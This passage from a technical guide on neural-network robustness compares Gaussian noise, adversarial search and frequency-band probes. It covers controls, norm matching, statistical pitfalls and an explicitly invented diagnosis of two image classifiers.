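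A stricter condition, dynamical isometry, requires nearly all the singular values of the whole network's Jacobian to be close to 1. A linear network whose weight matrices are random rotations satisfies it exactly. In such a network, noise, attacks and fixed patterns all have a gain of 1 at every depth, so the flat profile is accurate. An experimenter who claims that layers are alike should therefore show that an adversarial search also gives a flat profile. A search for the direction with the smallest gain is also worth running, because two layers with the same largest gain may shrink perturbations in other directions by different amounts.

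### Controls that separate the causes

A good way to test any probe is to double the weights of one layer, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether that layer stands out. If it does not, a flat profile is little evidence about the other layers. The table gives the expected results for this control and three others. Except in the top row, these results are for a readout that measures the length of the change a perturbation causes at each layer.

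| Cause of the flat profile | No perturbation | Norm halved | One layer's weights doubled | Adversarial search at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights cancel in the readout | score remains | almost no change | no change | still flat |
| Noise averages over directions | zero | response halves | that layer's gain doubles | layers separate |
| Normalisation hides scale | zero | response halves | no change after normalisation | flat if only scale differs |
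| Perturbation is too large | zero | falls by less than half | little change | still flat |
| Layers are alike | zero | response halves | that layer's gain doubles | still flat |

Doubling one singular value in the uniform layer, from 1.41 to 2.82, is harder to detect than doubling all of a layer's weights. It doubles the largest gain but raises the root-mean-square gain under Gaussian noise by only about 1.5%.

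Replacing the trained weights with random matrices of the same shapes, while keeping the inputs fixed, shows whether a profile depends on training. If the profile stays the same, it reflects the architecture or the inputs. Another test is to shuffle the entries within each trained matrix, which preserves the Frobenius norm but scrambles the singular directions. For the 100-input layer, shuffling leaves the Gaussian gain at 1.41 but cuts the largest gain from 10 to about 2.8, provided the layer's singular vectors have no special alignment with the coordinates. An attack profile that shuffling does not change therefore probably reflects the sizes of the weights more than how training arranged them.

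A different readout can reveal a difference that the original one discarded. *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently* (2026) compares three text perturbations in GPT-2 by their effects on the output, on the activations at each layer and on how widely each attention head spreads its attention. If one of these readouts is nearly the same across layers and another varies, the uniform scores are due to the choice of readout.

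Wu and colleagues found a second near-uniform result when they tested REEF, an earlier fingerprinting method that compares models' activations using centred kernel alignment. Its similarity maps for Llama-3.2-3B looked almost the same whether the other model was a fine-tuned copy, a smaller Llama or an unrelated Qwen model. They blame the method's handling of safetensors, a common file format for weights, but a file format should not alter the weights a program loads. A few dominant coordinates could also make the similarities look alike. Removing them, as Chan and colleagues did for GPT-2, would test that explanation.

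A small change to the loss would make TensorGuard's layer scores depend on the weights. If the loss is half the squared output length, ½‖Wx‖², its gradient with respect to the output is Wx, and the norm of its gradient with respect to the weights is ‖Wx‖ ‖x‖. A unit input to the 100-input layer then scores 10 along v₁ and 1 along any other singular direction. If the derivation is right, the original loss will still give scores of about 0.88 and 1.76 on Llama-3.2-1B when random matrices replace the trained ones, while the squared loss will give scores that depend on the weights.

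## Whether the families rank models the same way

A network that tolerates Gaussian noise better than another may still be more vulnerable to attacks or low-frequency changes. The ranking reverses, for example, between the running example and a layer whose 100 singular values are all 2. Gaussian noise has a root-mean-square gain of 1.41 in the running example and 2 in the other layer, so the running example is more stable by this measure. An adversarial search finds a gain of 10 in the running example and 2 in the other layer, so the running example is less stable under attack.

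Two families agree across models if they rank networks in the same order. They agree across inputs if the same images or questions are fragile under both, and across layers if their layer profiles have the same shape. One form of agreement doesn't imply the others. For example, two probes could pick out the same fragile images in every network and still identify different networks as the most stable.

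### Trade-offs between high and low frequencies

Changing only how a network is trained produces some of the clearest reversals. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in four ways: normally, with added Gaussian noise (σ up to 0.1), on adversarial examples, and with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies common corruptions to the test images at five severities. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the severities.

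| Corruption | Normal | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 70 | 92 | 82 | 81 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

Gaussian and adversarial training made networks more robust to noise and several blurs, which mostly alter high frequencies, but less robust to fog and contrast changes, which mostly alter low frequencies. Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the metric. It raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it did worse than normal training on mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors on each corruption with those of a normally trained network. On fog, for example, the adversarially trained network's error rate was 2.7 times that of the normally trained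 one.

Corruptions differ in size as well as in frequency, so Yin and colleagues also added filtered noise of a fixed norm. In the narrowest low-frequency band they tested, the normal network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. Under high-frequency noise it did far worse than both, so changing the frequency alone was enough to reverse the ranking.

Their explanation is that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. Putting a low-pass filter in front of the network similarly raised accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast.

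But frequency doesn't explain everything. The researchers trained another network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though it had become less sensitive to low-frequency waves. The random noise probably didn't reproduce the way real fog's frequencies combine to form a connected haze.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found no such trade-off in a vision transformer, but they tested fewer corruptions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, they fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet images with either blur or Gaussian noise. Blur training raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Training on either corruption made little or no difference to accuracy on the other.

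Gao and colleagues classify blur as a low-frequency corruption because it leaves the low frequencies in place. But the change it makes to the image, δ, consists mainly of the high frequencies it removes. So although blur and noise can both disturb high frequencies, robustness to one need not carry over to the other. The study did not test fog or contrast, which had degraded the earlier networks' performance most.

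### Input dimensions that training leaves unused

*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compares networks that differ only in their optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same learning rate to every weight, while Adam and RMSProp adjust each weight's step using its past gradients. On seven datasets, the three optimisers gave similar clean accuracy, but the SGD networks were the most accurate under Gaussian noise, L2 attacks and L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy averaged over these perturbations was 55.7% for SGD, 45.3% for Adam and 47.6% for RMSProp.

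The researchers then divided the spectrum into ten bands with equal numbers of frequencies and added noise of equal strength to each. Noise in the lowest band lowered accuracy by similar amounts for all three optimisers, so a probe confined to that band would have missed the differences that appeared in the higher bands. On CIFAR-100, the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp were especially vulnerable to noise in the middle and upper-middle bands.

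High frequencies matter little to clean accuracy on these datasets. Accuracy on the original test images stayed high even after Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images. If a network can do its task without certain input dimensions, training does little to constrain how it responds to them.

A linear model with three inputs shows how the optimiser can then make a difference. Suppose no training input has a component along the highest-frequency pattern, (1, −2, 1). The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a linear combination of training inputs, so it has no component along that pattern either. For example, the gradient might be (3, 1, −1), whose dot product with the pattern is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. Ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves the weights' component along the pattern at its initial value.

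Sign gradient descent, a simplified relative of Adam and RMSProp, uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. The gradient becomes (1, 1, −1), and its dot product with the unused pattern is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so each such step changes the unused weight. The clean loss doesn't depend on that weight, so reducing that loss in later training doesn't require correcting the change.

Ma and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, with true weights of 5 and 10 on the two frequencies in use. The squared length of the weight vector was 14.6% greater under sign descent than under ordinary descent, which implies a weight of about 4.3 on the unused frequency, compared with an initial value of 0.02. Sign descent raised the gain for Gaussian noise and for the worst-case perturbation by about 7%, but raised the gain at the unused frequency about 200-fold. A frequency probe would therefore detect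 this difference much more easily than a Gaussian or adversarial probe.

For full networks, the evidence for this mechanism is indirect. The product of the layers' largest possible gains was smallest for SGD on every dataset, but it predicted the size of the difference in robustness poorly. On CIFAR-100, the three products were within 4% of each other, while robust accuracy differed by 8 to 10 percentage points. Ma and colleagues report consistent robustness results for vision transformers and an audio dataset.

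### Class selectivity

Other changes to a network can help against common corruptions and hurt against attacks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, studied how strongly individual units favour one class. They define a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its mean activation for the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Adding a selectivity term to the training loss let the researchers raise or lower the average across the network.

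In ResNet-18 networks trained on TinyImageNet, lowering selectivity raised accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. But it made the networks more vulnerable to fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent attacks. Conversely, training on adversarial examples raised selectivity, while AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, lowered it.

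To explain the trade-off, Leavitt and Morcos measured the dimensionality of the change in each layer's activations by counting the principal components needed to cover 95% of the variance. Both corruptions and attacks caused higher-dimensional changes in low-selectivity networks, and the increase in early layers was much larger for attacks. Units in these networks were also more consistently sensitive from one image to the next. Leavitt and Morcos argue that this gives an attack more units to exploit.

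The low-selectivity networks also had larger Jacobian norms. If these are Frobenius norms, very faint Gaussian noise should change these networks' outputs more, even though they classify visibly corrupted images better. The study measures "average-case" robustness as accuracy on a set of common corruptions, which may rank networks differently from the average gain for small random perturbations.

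Selectivity can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 results. Lowering selectivity helped against every corruption of TinyImageNet, whereas Gaussian training helped against noise and hurt against fog. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, although higher selectivity should leave that accuracy unchanged or reduce it.

### Noise structures that transfer

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether different perturbations change a layer's activations in similar directions, using a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. For each perturbation, they measured the changes in a layer's activations and computed the covariance of those changes, which records the directions in which they vary most. They then injected Gaussian noise with this covariance into the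 layer and retrained the later layers on clean images.

Noise with the right structure worked much better than unstructured noise of the same total variance. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with structured noise, 29% with unstructured noise and 30% without noise.

Structures derived from three gradient-based attacks were almost interchangeable as defences, and the structure derived from Gaussian input noise was about as good. Against a weak attack, the Gaussian structure gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for the structure derived from that attack. Against a strong attack, it did better, with 33% compared with 25%.

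The likely reason is that the earlier layers shape both perturbations. They amplify Gaussian input noise most strongly in certain directions, as in the running example, and an attack tends to push the activations along those directions too.

Structures derived from rotation, motion blur, obstruction and most other everyday changes gave little protection against other changes. The main exceptions were Gaussian and impulse noise, which protected against each other, and snow, whose structure also helped against changes in brightness. Structured noise could also help a vision transformer, but that additional experiment did not test transfer between perturbations.

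### One common factor or several

The families may rank models the same way partly because they all depend on overall gain. Halving every singular value of a layer halves its gain for Gaussian noise, attacks and every fixed pattern. In a linear model with d inputs and one output, the worst-case gain is always √d times the root-mean-square gain for noise, so noise and attacks must rank all such models with the same d in the same order. This fits the optimiser comparison, where SGD came first under noise and both kinds of attack.

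Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that very different perturbations can have similar effects. They took adversarial examples and tried to restore the correct label by adding noise, reducing colour depth or compressing the image. At equal L2 norm, the methods performed similarly, with accuracy peaking at about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. None of these perturbations targets the network's most sensitive direction, so the result is not evidence that attacks would rank networks the same way.

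A network can also become less sensitive in many directions while remaining highly sensitive in one. *Band-limited Training and Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks trained to discard high frequencies tolerate Gaussian noise better but are no more resistant to gradient-based attacks. In the running example, reducing the gain from 1 to 0 in 80 of the 99 directions lowers the root-mean-square gain from 1.41 to 1.09 but leaves the largest gain at 10.

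Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, make the most explicit case that the two are separate properties. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a subset of ImageNet and scored robustness to each perturbation as accuracy under it divided by clean accuracy. Training on one kind of noise protected against other kinds, and the same was true of blurs and attacks. Training on ten common perturbations raised the average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97 but did not improve robustness to attacks, and the score against fast gradient sign attacks stayed at 0.02.

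In the other direction, training on projected gradient descent attacks left the average score for common perturbations at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues took this as evidence of independence, but the scores for individual perturbations changed greatly. They rose from 0.81 to 0.95 for Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur, and fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast and from 0.89 to 0.81 for translation.

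The average also depends on which perturbations a benchmark includes. Laugros and colleagues kept one noise and one blur because robustness to one noise overlaps with robustness to others, and the same is true of blurs. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark, has three noises and four blurs. Weighting their scores in those proportions would give averages of 0.83 for the normal network and 0.88 for the adversarially trained one, which looks like a common factor. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that benchmarks should avoid such overlaps.

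The size of the adversarial perturbations used in training may explain more of the disagreement. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) points out that earlier comparisons used published robust models without adjusting this size. Training with perturbations that are too large could hide a benefit that smaller ones would provide.

A change in overall gain therefore tends to make the families agree, while a change in which directions a network is sensitive to produces trade-offs between them. The optimiser results mostly resemble a change in gain, although the difference was concentrated in the higher frequency bands. The reversals between fog and noise, and the failure of rotation or blur structures to transfer, can only be explained by a change in the sensitive directions.

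### Newer vision and multimodal models

Most of the networks above are small convolutional classifiers, but the ranking of newer models also depends on the perturbation. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that vision transformers handle natural variation well but lose more robustness than convolutional networks when a perturbation changes the phases of an image's frequencies. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large image encoders from OpenAI and Meta on nine categories of everyday edits, such as compression and brightness changes, and found that the encoders were generally not robust.

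Rankings of vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, show similar disagreements. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven of these models. Without perturbations, AVA-VLA completed 95% of tasks and CogACT 94%, but with perturbations, CogACT completed 58% and AVA-VLA 50%. Some perturbations affected some models much more than others. UniVLA came last both with and without perturbations, so part of the ranking stayed the same.

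There is also some evidence of shared robustness. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), models trained on more diverse data were more robust to several types of perturbation. Changes to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position reduced performance the most, while changes to the instructions reduced it much less. Those differences partly reflect the strength chosen for each perturbation, since no common norm measures both a change in camera angle and a change in wording.

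### Agreement across inputs and layers

The families may rank inputs more similarly than they rank models. Gabor and Perlin noise affected largely the same ImageNet photographs, perhaps because those images lay close to a decision boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that adversarial examples close to the original images are unusually sensitive to further perturbation, which fits the same explanation. To test for any other shared cause, an experimenter would need to compare images at similar distances from a decision boundary.

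Typos and homophones gave different profiles across the layers of the same language model. *Not All Layers Are Equal in Image-to-Video Transfer* (2026) reports more agreement among perturbations in two video models, VideoMAE and ViCLIP. It combines three spatial perturbations, such as blur and cropping, with three temporal ones, such as shuffling frames, into a score for each layer. Leaving out any one of the six did not change the shape of the profile.

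This test shows that no single perturbation determines the result, but it doesn't show that the individual profiles match. If three unrelated profiles have equal variance, the average of all three still has an expected correlation of about 0.8 with the average of any two. Plotting each perturbation separately would be a stricter test.

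## Choosing and calibrating a perturbation for a diagnosis

The right perturbation depends on what the experimenter wants to find out. The table lists six common questions and gives a suitable probe and control for each, along with a conclusion that the result would not justify.

| Question | Family | Readout | Control | Unjustified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How will the network behave under sensor noise? | Gaussian noise at the camera's own σ | Error rate, image by image | Real noisy photographs | Attacks of this size are harmless |
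| How stable is it in the worst case? | Adversarial search within a stated norm | Largest output change, or smallest norm that changes the label | Random noise of equal norm; a search without gradients | No stronger attack exists |
| Does it rely on fine or coarse detail? | High-pass and low-pass filters | Loss of accuracy | Noise with the norm of the removed content | Noise in that band would do equal harm |
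| Does it respond to a suspected feature? | Fixed pattern, swept over frequency, orientation and phase | Gain | The same pattern with its pixels shuffled | A weak response means a stable network |
| Which layer amplifies a disturbance? | Noise injected at one layer at a time, plus a search at each layer | Relative activation change | The same architecture with random weights | That layer causes the errors |
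| How do two models differ? | At least two families, on the same inputs | Response at every size | A second training run of each model | One model is more robust in general |

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* gives two reasons for using Gaussian noise to imitate sensor noise. The sum of many small independent disturbances tends towards a bell curve, and Gaussian noise is common in real imaging, for example from sensor readout and heat. The variance of noise from counting photons, however, grows with brightness. An experimenter who has the camera can photograph a still scene repeatedly and measure how the noise's σ changes from dark areas to bright ones.

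### What to hold equal

Comparing two perturbations means holding some measure of their size equal, and the choice of measure can reverse the result.

Equal L2 norms are the natural choice for comparing gains, while an L∞ limit suits changes that must stay small at every pixel. Suppose v₁ in the 100-input layer lies along a single coordinate. At an L2 norm of 1, changing only that coordinate gives a response of 10, and changing all 100 coordinates by 0.1 gives 1.41. At an L∞ norm of 0.1, the single-coordinate change gives a response of only 1, while the spread-out change still gives 1.41.

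Matching by signal-to-noise ratio makes the noise in each band proportional to the image's content in that band. In the earlier example, noise of norm 1 typically gave a response of 2.44 in a 20-dimensional band with v₁ and 1 in a 20-dimensional band without it. If the image's content has norm 2 in the band with v₁ and norm 20 in the other, noise with 10% of the content's norm typically gives responses of 0.49 and 2, so the band without v₁ looks more fragile.

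Matching by equal effect means scaling each perturbation until it changes the output of the network it targets by a set amount. Suppose an attack of norm 1 on network A changes A's output by 10 and a third network's by 2, while an attack of norm 1 on network B changes B's output by 2 and the third network's by 1. At equal norm, the attack on A transfers better. If the responses stay linear, changing B's output by 10 takes an attack of norm 5, which changes the third network's output by 5, so the attack on B now transfers better. McNeal and Ratan Murty got reliable transfer from their robust models only with this kind of matching.

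### Matching perturbations on a small colour image

A 32 × 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to (8/255)√3,072, or about 1.74. Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 has about the same norm. A sinusoid's root-mean-square value is its amplitude divided by √2, so it needs an amplitude of about 11.3/255 to match that norm.

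| Perturbation | Setting for an L2 norm of about 1.74 | Largest change to a coordinate | L2 norm if no coordinate may change by more than 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign step | 8/255 at every coordinate | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 8/255 | about 30/255 | about 0.47 |
| Sinusoid in all three channels | amplitude 11.3/255 | 11.3/255 | 1.23 |
| One pixel | black to white | 255/255 | 0.05 |

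Matching the Gaussian noise to the attack by L∞ norm instead of L2 norm would make the noise 3.7 times weaker. An attack with many small steps often leaves some coordinates inside the limit, so its L2 norm can be below 1.74. Clipping pixel values to the valid range also reduces the norm. The Gaussian control should therefore match the L2 norm of the final, clipped perturbation.

A filter removes whatever the image contains in the chosen band, so once the experimenter has fixed the cut-off, the image determines the norm of the perturbation. The same high-pass or low-pass filter might make a change of norm 3 in a photograph of grass and 0.2 in one of clear sky. Weakening a band instead of removing it gives the experimenter some control over the norm, and Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used this to keep the error constant across bands.

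The matched-norm control for complete removal has to be made separately for each image. The experimenter subtracts the filtered image from the original, measures the norm of the difference, and adds Gaussian noise of that norm to the original. In the earlier 100-input example, removing content of norm 3 changed the output by 30 or by 3, depending on the content's direction, while this noise typically changes the output by 4.2. Adding noise of the same norm only within the filtered band is a useful extra control, because it shows whether the harm comes from losing the content or from any disturbance in that band.

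### The procedure

1. Run a pilot on a few dozen inputs, doubling the perturbation's size each time.
2. Find the range of sizes between a response too small to measure and one that has reached the readout's limit.
3. Fix the readout and the scoring rules before the main run.
4. Run matched random controls, and run the probe on the same architecture with random weights.
5. Repeat over inputs and noise seeds, and over training runs if the claim is about a training method.
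6. Report the response at every size, with intervals.

Skipping the pilot can make a comparison uninformative. In *HOLE* (2025), a ResNet-50 classified 89.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 10.0% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and 10.0% under Poisson noise, which imitates photon counting. Random guessing among ten classes also gives 10%, so the scores can't be used to tell which noise is worse for the network. A vision transformer in the same experiment kept more than 89% accuracy under Poisson noise and 62.0% under salt-and-pepper noise.

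Bernhard and colleagues had the same problem with adversarial attacks. They trained networks to give similar scores to an image and its low-pass or high-pass filtered copy, then attacked them with perturbations limited to an L∞ norm of 0.03. On SVHN, accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 41%. On CIFAR-10, it was 0% for every network trained with a single filter, although their accuracy on clean images ranged from 74% to 92%, and a smaller limit might have revealed differences in their robustness.

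A perturbation can also be too weak. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercially hosted vision-language models on computer-generated puzzles about geometry and physics. The researchers added Gaussian noise with σ = 15, 25 and 40 on the 0–255 scale to 680 images. Beforehand, they viewed examples from all 34 kinds of puzzle at each noise level and judged every one still readable. That check guards against noise that destroys the evidence, but it cannot show that the noise is strong enough to matter. At σ = 40, no model lost more than 6.1 percentage points.

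Those losses should also be judged against a baseline. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score about 34% on the study's main question set. Claude Opus 5 had the largest loss, falling from 62.4% to 56.2%, which is about a fifth of its margin over that baseline. A model called Inkling fell from 38.7% to 34.4%, losing nearly all of its margin. Inkling therefore looks more sensitive than Claude Opus 5 by share of margin lost, although its raw loss was smaller.

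Jawaid and colleagues warn against treating such small differences as a precise measure. Each noise level had 3,400 questions. If a tenth of the answers changed from right to wrong by chance and another tenth from wrong to right, the change in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The true standard error is probably higher, because each image came with five questions.

#### Fixing the readout

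Scoring rules can reverse a result. Labiosa and colleagues first limited language models' answers to 100 tokens and scored unfinished answers as empty. Under these rules, a small trained add-on in Phi-3.5 appeared to raise accuracy on misspelled problems by 7.3 percentage points. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same add-on lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The add-on had scored well under the short limit because it made answers shorter, so more of them finished. Similarly, a perturbation that makes a model write longer answers could look harmful only because fewer of them finish within the limit.

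Choosing a readout after seeing the results also makes false findings more likely. If an experimenter tries five independent readouts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%.

The records should pair each clean prediction with the perturbed prediction for the same image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, point out that the loss of accuracy equals the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. If 60 images in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 50 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point although 110 predictions have changed. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in confidence. A system that accepts only predictions with a probability of at least 0.8 would reject a correct prediction that drops from 0.9 to 0.6,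 even though it still counts as correct.

#### Controls and repetition

A network with random weights performs at chance, so this control has to compare activation changes, not error rates. The experimenter should average over several random networks and, if they use batch normalisation, recompute the stored means and variances.

An experiment has to be repeated across everything its conclusion is meant to generalize over, such as initial weights or noise patterns. Preble and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with new initial weights and new noise, and plotted 95% bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by recomputing a result on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. Jawaid and colleagues used one noise pattern per image and only rescaled it for the three strengths. This keeps differences between patterns from affecting the comparison between strengths, but any peculiarity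 of a pattern affects all three, so the estimate relies on averaging over many images.

New inputs are usually a better use of computing time than new noise draws. Suppose the gain has a standard deviation of 0.5 between images and 0.1 between draws on the same image. One draw on each of 100 images gives an average gain with a standard error of 0.05. Ten draws on each of ten images take the same number of runs, but the standard error is 0.16.

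### Why 32 layers are not 32 samples

A correlation between two layer profiles has far fewer independent data points than there are layers, because each layer's output depends on the output of the layer before it. For example, a disturbance that is large at layer 10 will usually be large at layer 11.

If the correlation between neighbouring layers is a in one profile and b in the other, and it fades geometrically with distance, N layers carry about as much information about the correlation between the profiles as

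N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

independent points. With 32 layers and a = b = 0.9, that is about 3.4 points.

Labiosa and colleagues accounted for dependence between neighbouring layers with a moving-block bootstrap, which resamples runs of neighbouring layers instead of single ones. They used blocks of five layers and 10,000 resamples. This is better than treating every layer as independent, but a 32-layer model holds only about six non-overlapping blocks of that size, so the interval is itself uncertain. Testing whether the same relationship appears in more models adds much more information than recording activations at more points inside each layer, which adds very little.

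### How to judge a probe

A good probe should give nearly the same scores when repeated with new seeds and inputs. It should also distinguish layers or models known to differ, such as a layer before and after its weights are doubled, or normally and adversarially trained copies of a network. Finally, its scores should predict something measured in another way.

A wide spread of scores doesn't show that a probe separates models reliably. Wu and colleagues favoured random perturbations partly because their scores had 2.3 times the variance of those from structured perturbations, but unstable scores also have high variance. Suppose one probe gives two models scores of 1.0 and 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across repeated runs. Another gives them scores of 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 2. The first probe separates the models far more reliably, despite its smaller spread.

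Spread also depends on the scale of the score. Squaring the scores 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 4 and 9, which triples the variance relative to the squared mean without adding information. McNeal and Ratan Murty argued that sensitivity to attacks distinguishes models of the visual brain better than prediction accuracy does, because it varies more between models. The greater spread shows that the models differ in sensitivity, but deciding which is closer to the brain would require recordings of people's responses to the perturbed images.

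Wei and colleagues directly tested whether synthetic corruption predicts which images a classifier will get wrong when they are photographed again from a screen or a print. They applied nine kinds of corruption, each at two strengths, to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the photographs it classified correctly when clean by the average probability it gave the correct class under corruption. They then compared this ranking with the classifier's failures on the new photographs. The table shows the share of failures under mild conditions that fell within the riskiest 20% of images.

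| Ranking | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Natural transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |

A random choice would find about 20%. Clean confidence alone provides most of the improvement over chance, and the corruptions add another 9 percentage points. When the researchers reassigned the corruption scores among images of the same class, the ranking got worse, so the scores must carry information about individual images as well as their classes.

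A probe should also predict results on models that weren't used to design it. The gradient and rank measures that Labiosa and colleagues tried failed to do this.

### An invented diagnosis of two models

In this invented example, two image classifiers, A and B, each label 94% of 32 × 32 colour photographs correctly. In the pilot, an attack with an L2 norm of 1.74 changes every label in both models, so the main run uses a norm of 0.1, where halving the perturbation halves the response. The readout is the gain from the image to the ten class scores, averaged over 500 images, and the adversarial search maximises this gain. Each frequency band contains a third of the image's 3,072 dimensions.

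| Perturbation | Gain in A | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Adversarial search | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Low-frequency noise | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Middle-frequency noise | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| High-frequency noise | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Strongest single sinusoid | 4.5 | 0.3 |

A looks more stable under Gaussian noise and B under attack. Multiplying the squared Gaussian gain by 3,072 gives the sum of the squared singular values, which is about 31 for A and 60 for B. A's most sensitive direction contributes 5.0² = 25 of its 31, while B's contributes about 6 of its 60. A is therefore highly sensitive in one direction and insensitive in most others, while B is moderately sensitive in about ten directions.

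The band noise test shows that A's sensitive direction lies in the middle frequencies. In a sweep over sinusoids, A's gain peaks sharply at vertical stripes with 12 cycles across the image. This gain is nine-tenths of A's largest gain for any perturbation, so these stripes make up most of the sensitive direction.

To find where A amplifies the stripes, the experimenter divides the relative activation change they cause by the change caused by Gaussian noise of equal norm. This ratio is 1.1 after the first of the network's four stages, 30 after the second, and 45 in the class scores. In B, and in copies of A with random weights, it stays between 0.8 and 1.5 throughout. Training has evidently made A's second stage amplify these stripes.

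As a check, the experimenter adds a filter that removes only this frequency from both models' inputs, then repeats the adversarial search through the filter. A's largest gain falls from 5.0 to 2.2, while B's stays at 2.5. A's clean accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, so its accuracy hardly depends on the frequency it is so sensitive to.

The experimenter has also set aside two collections of real photographs for testing the diagnosis. On dim, grainy photographs, A scores 91% and B 88%. On photographs taken through a window screen whose mesh produces stripes near the sensitive frequency, A scores 71% and B 90%. These results come from one trained copy of each model, so they don't show whether A's training method tends to produce this weakness. Testing that would require several more training runs.
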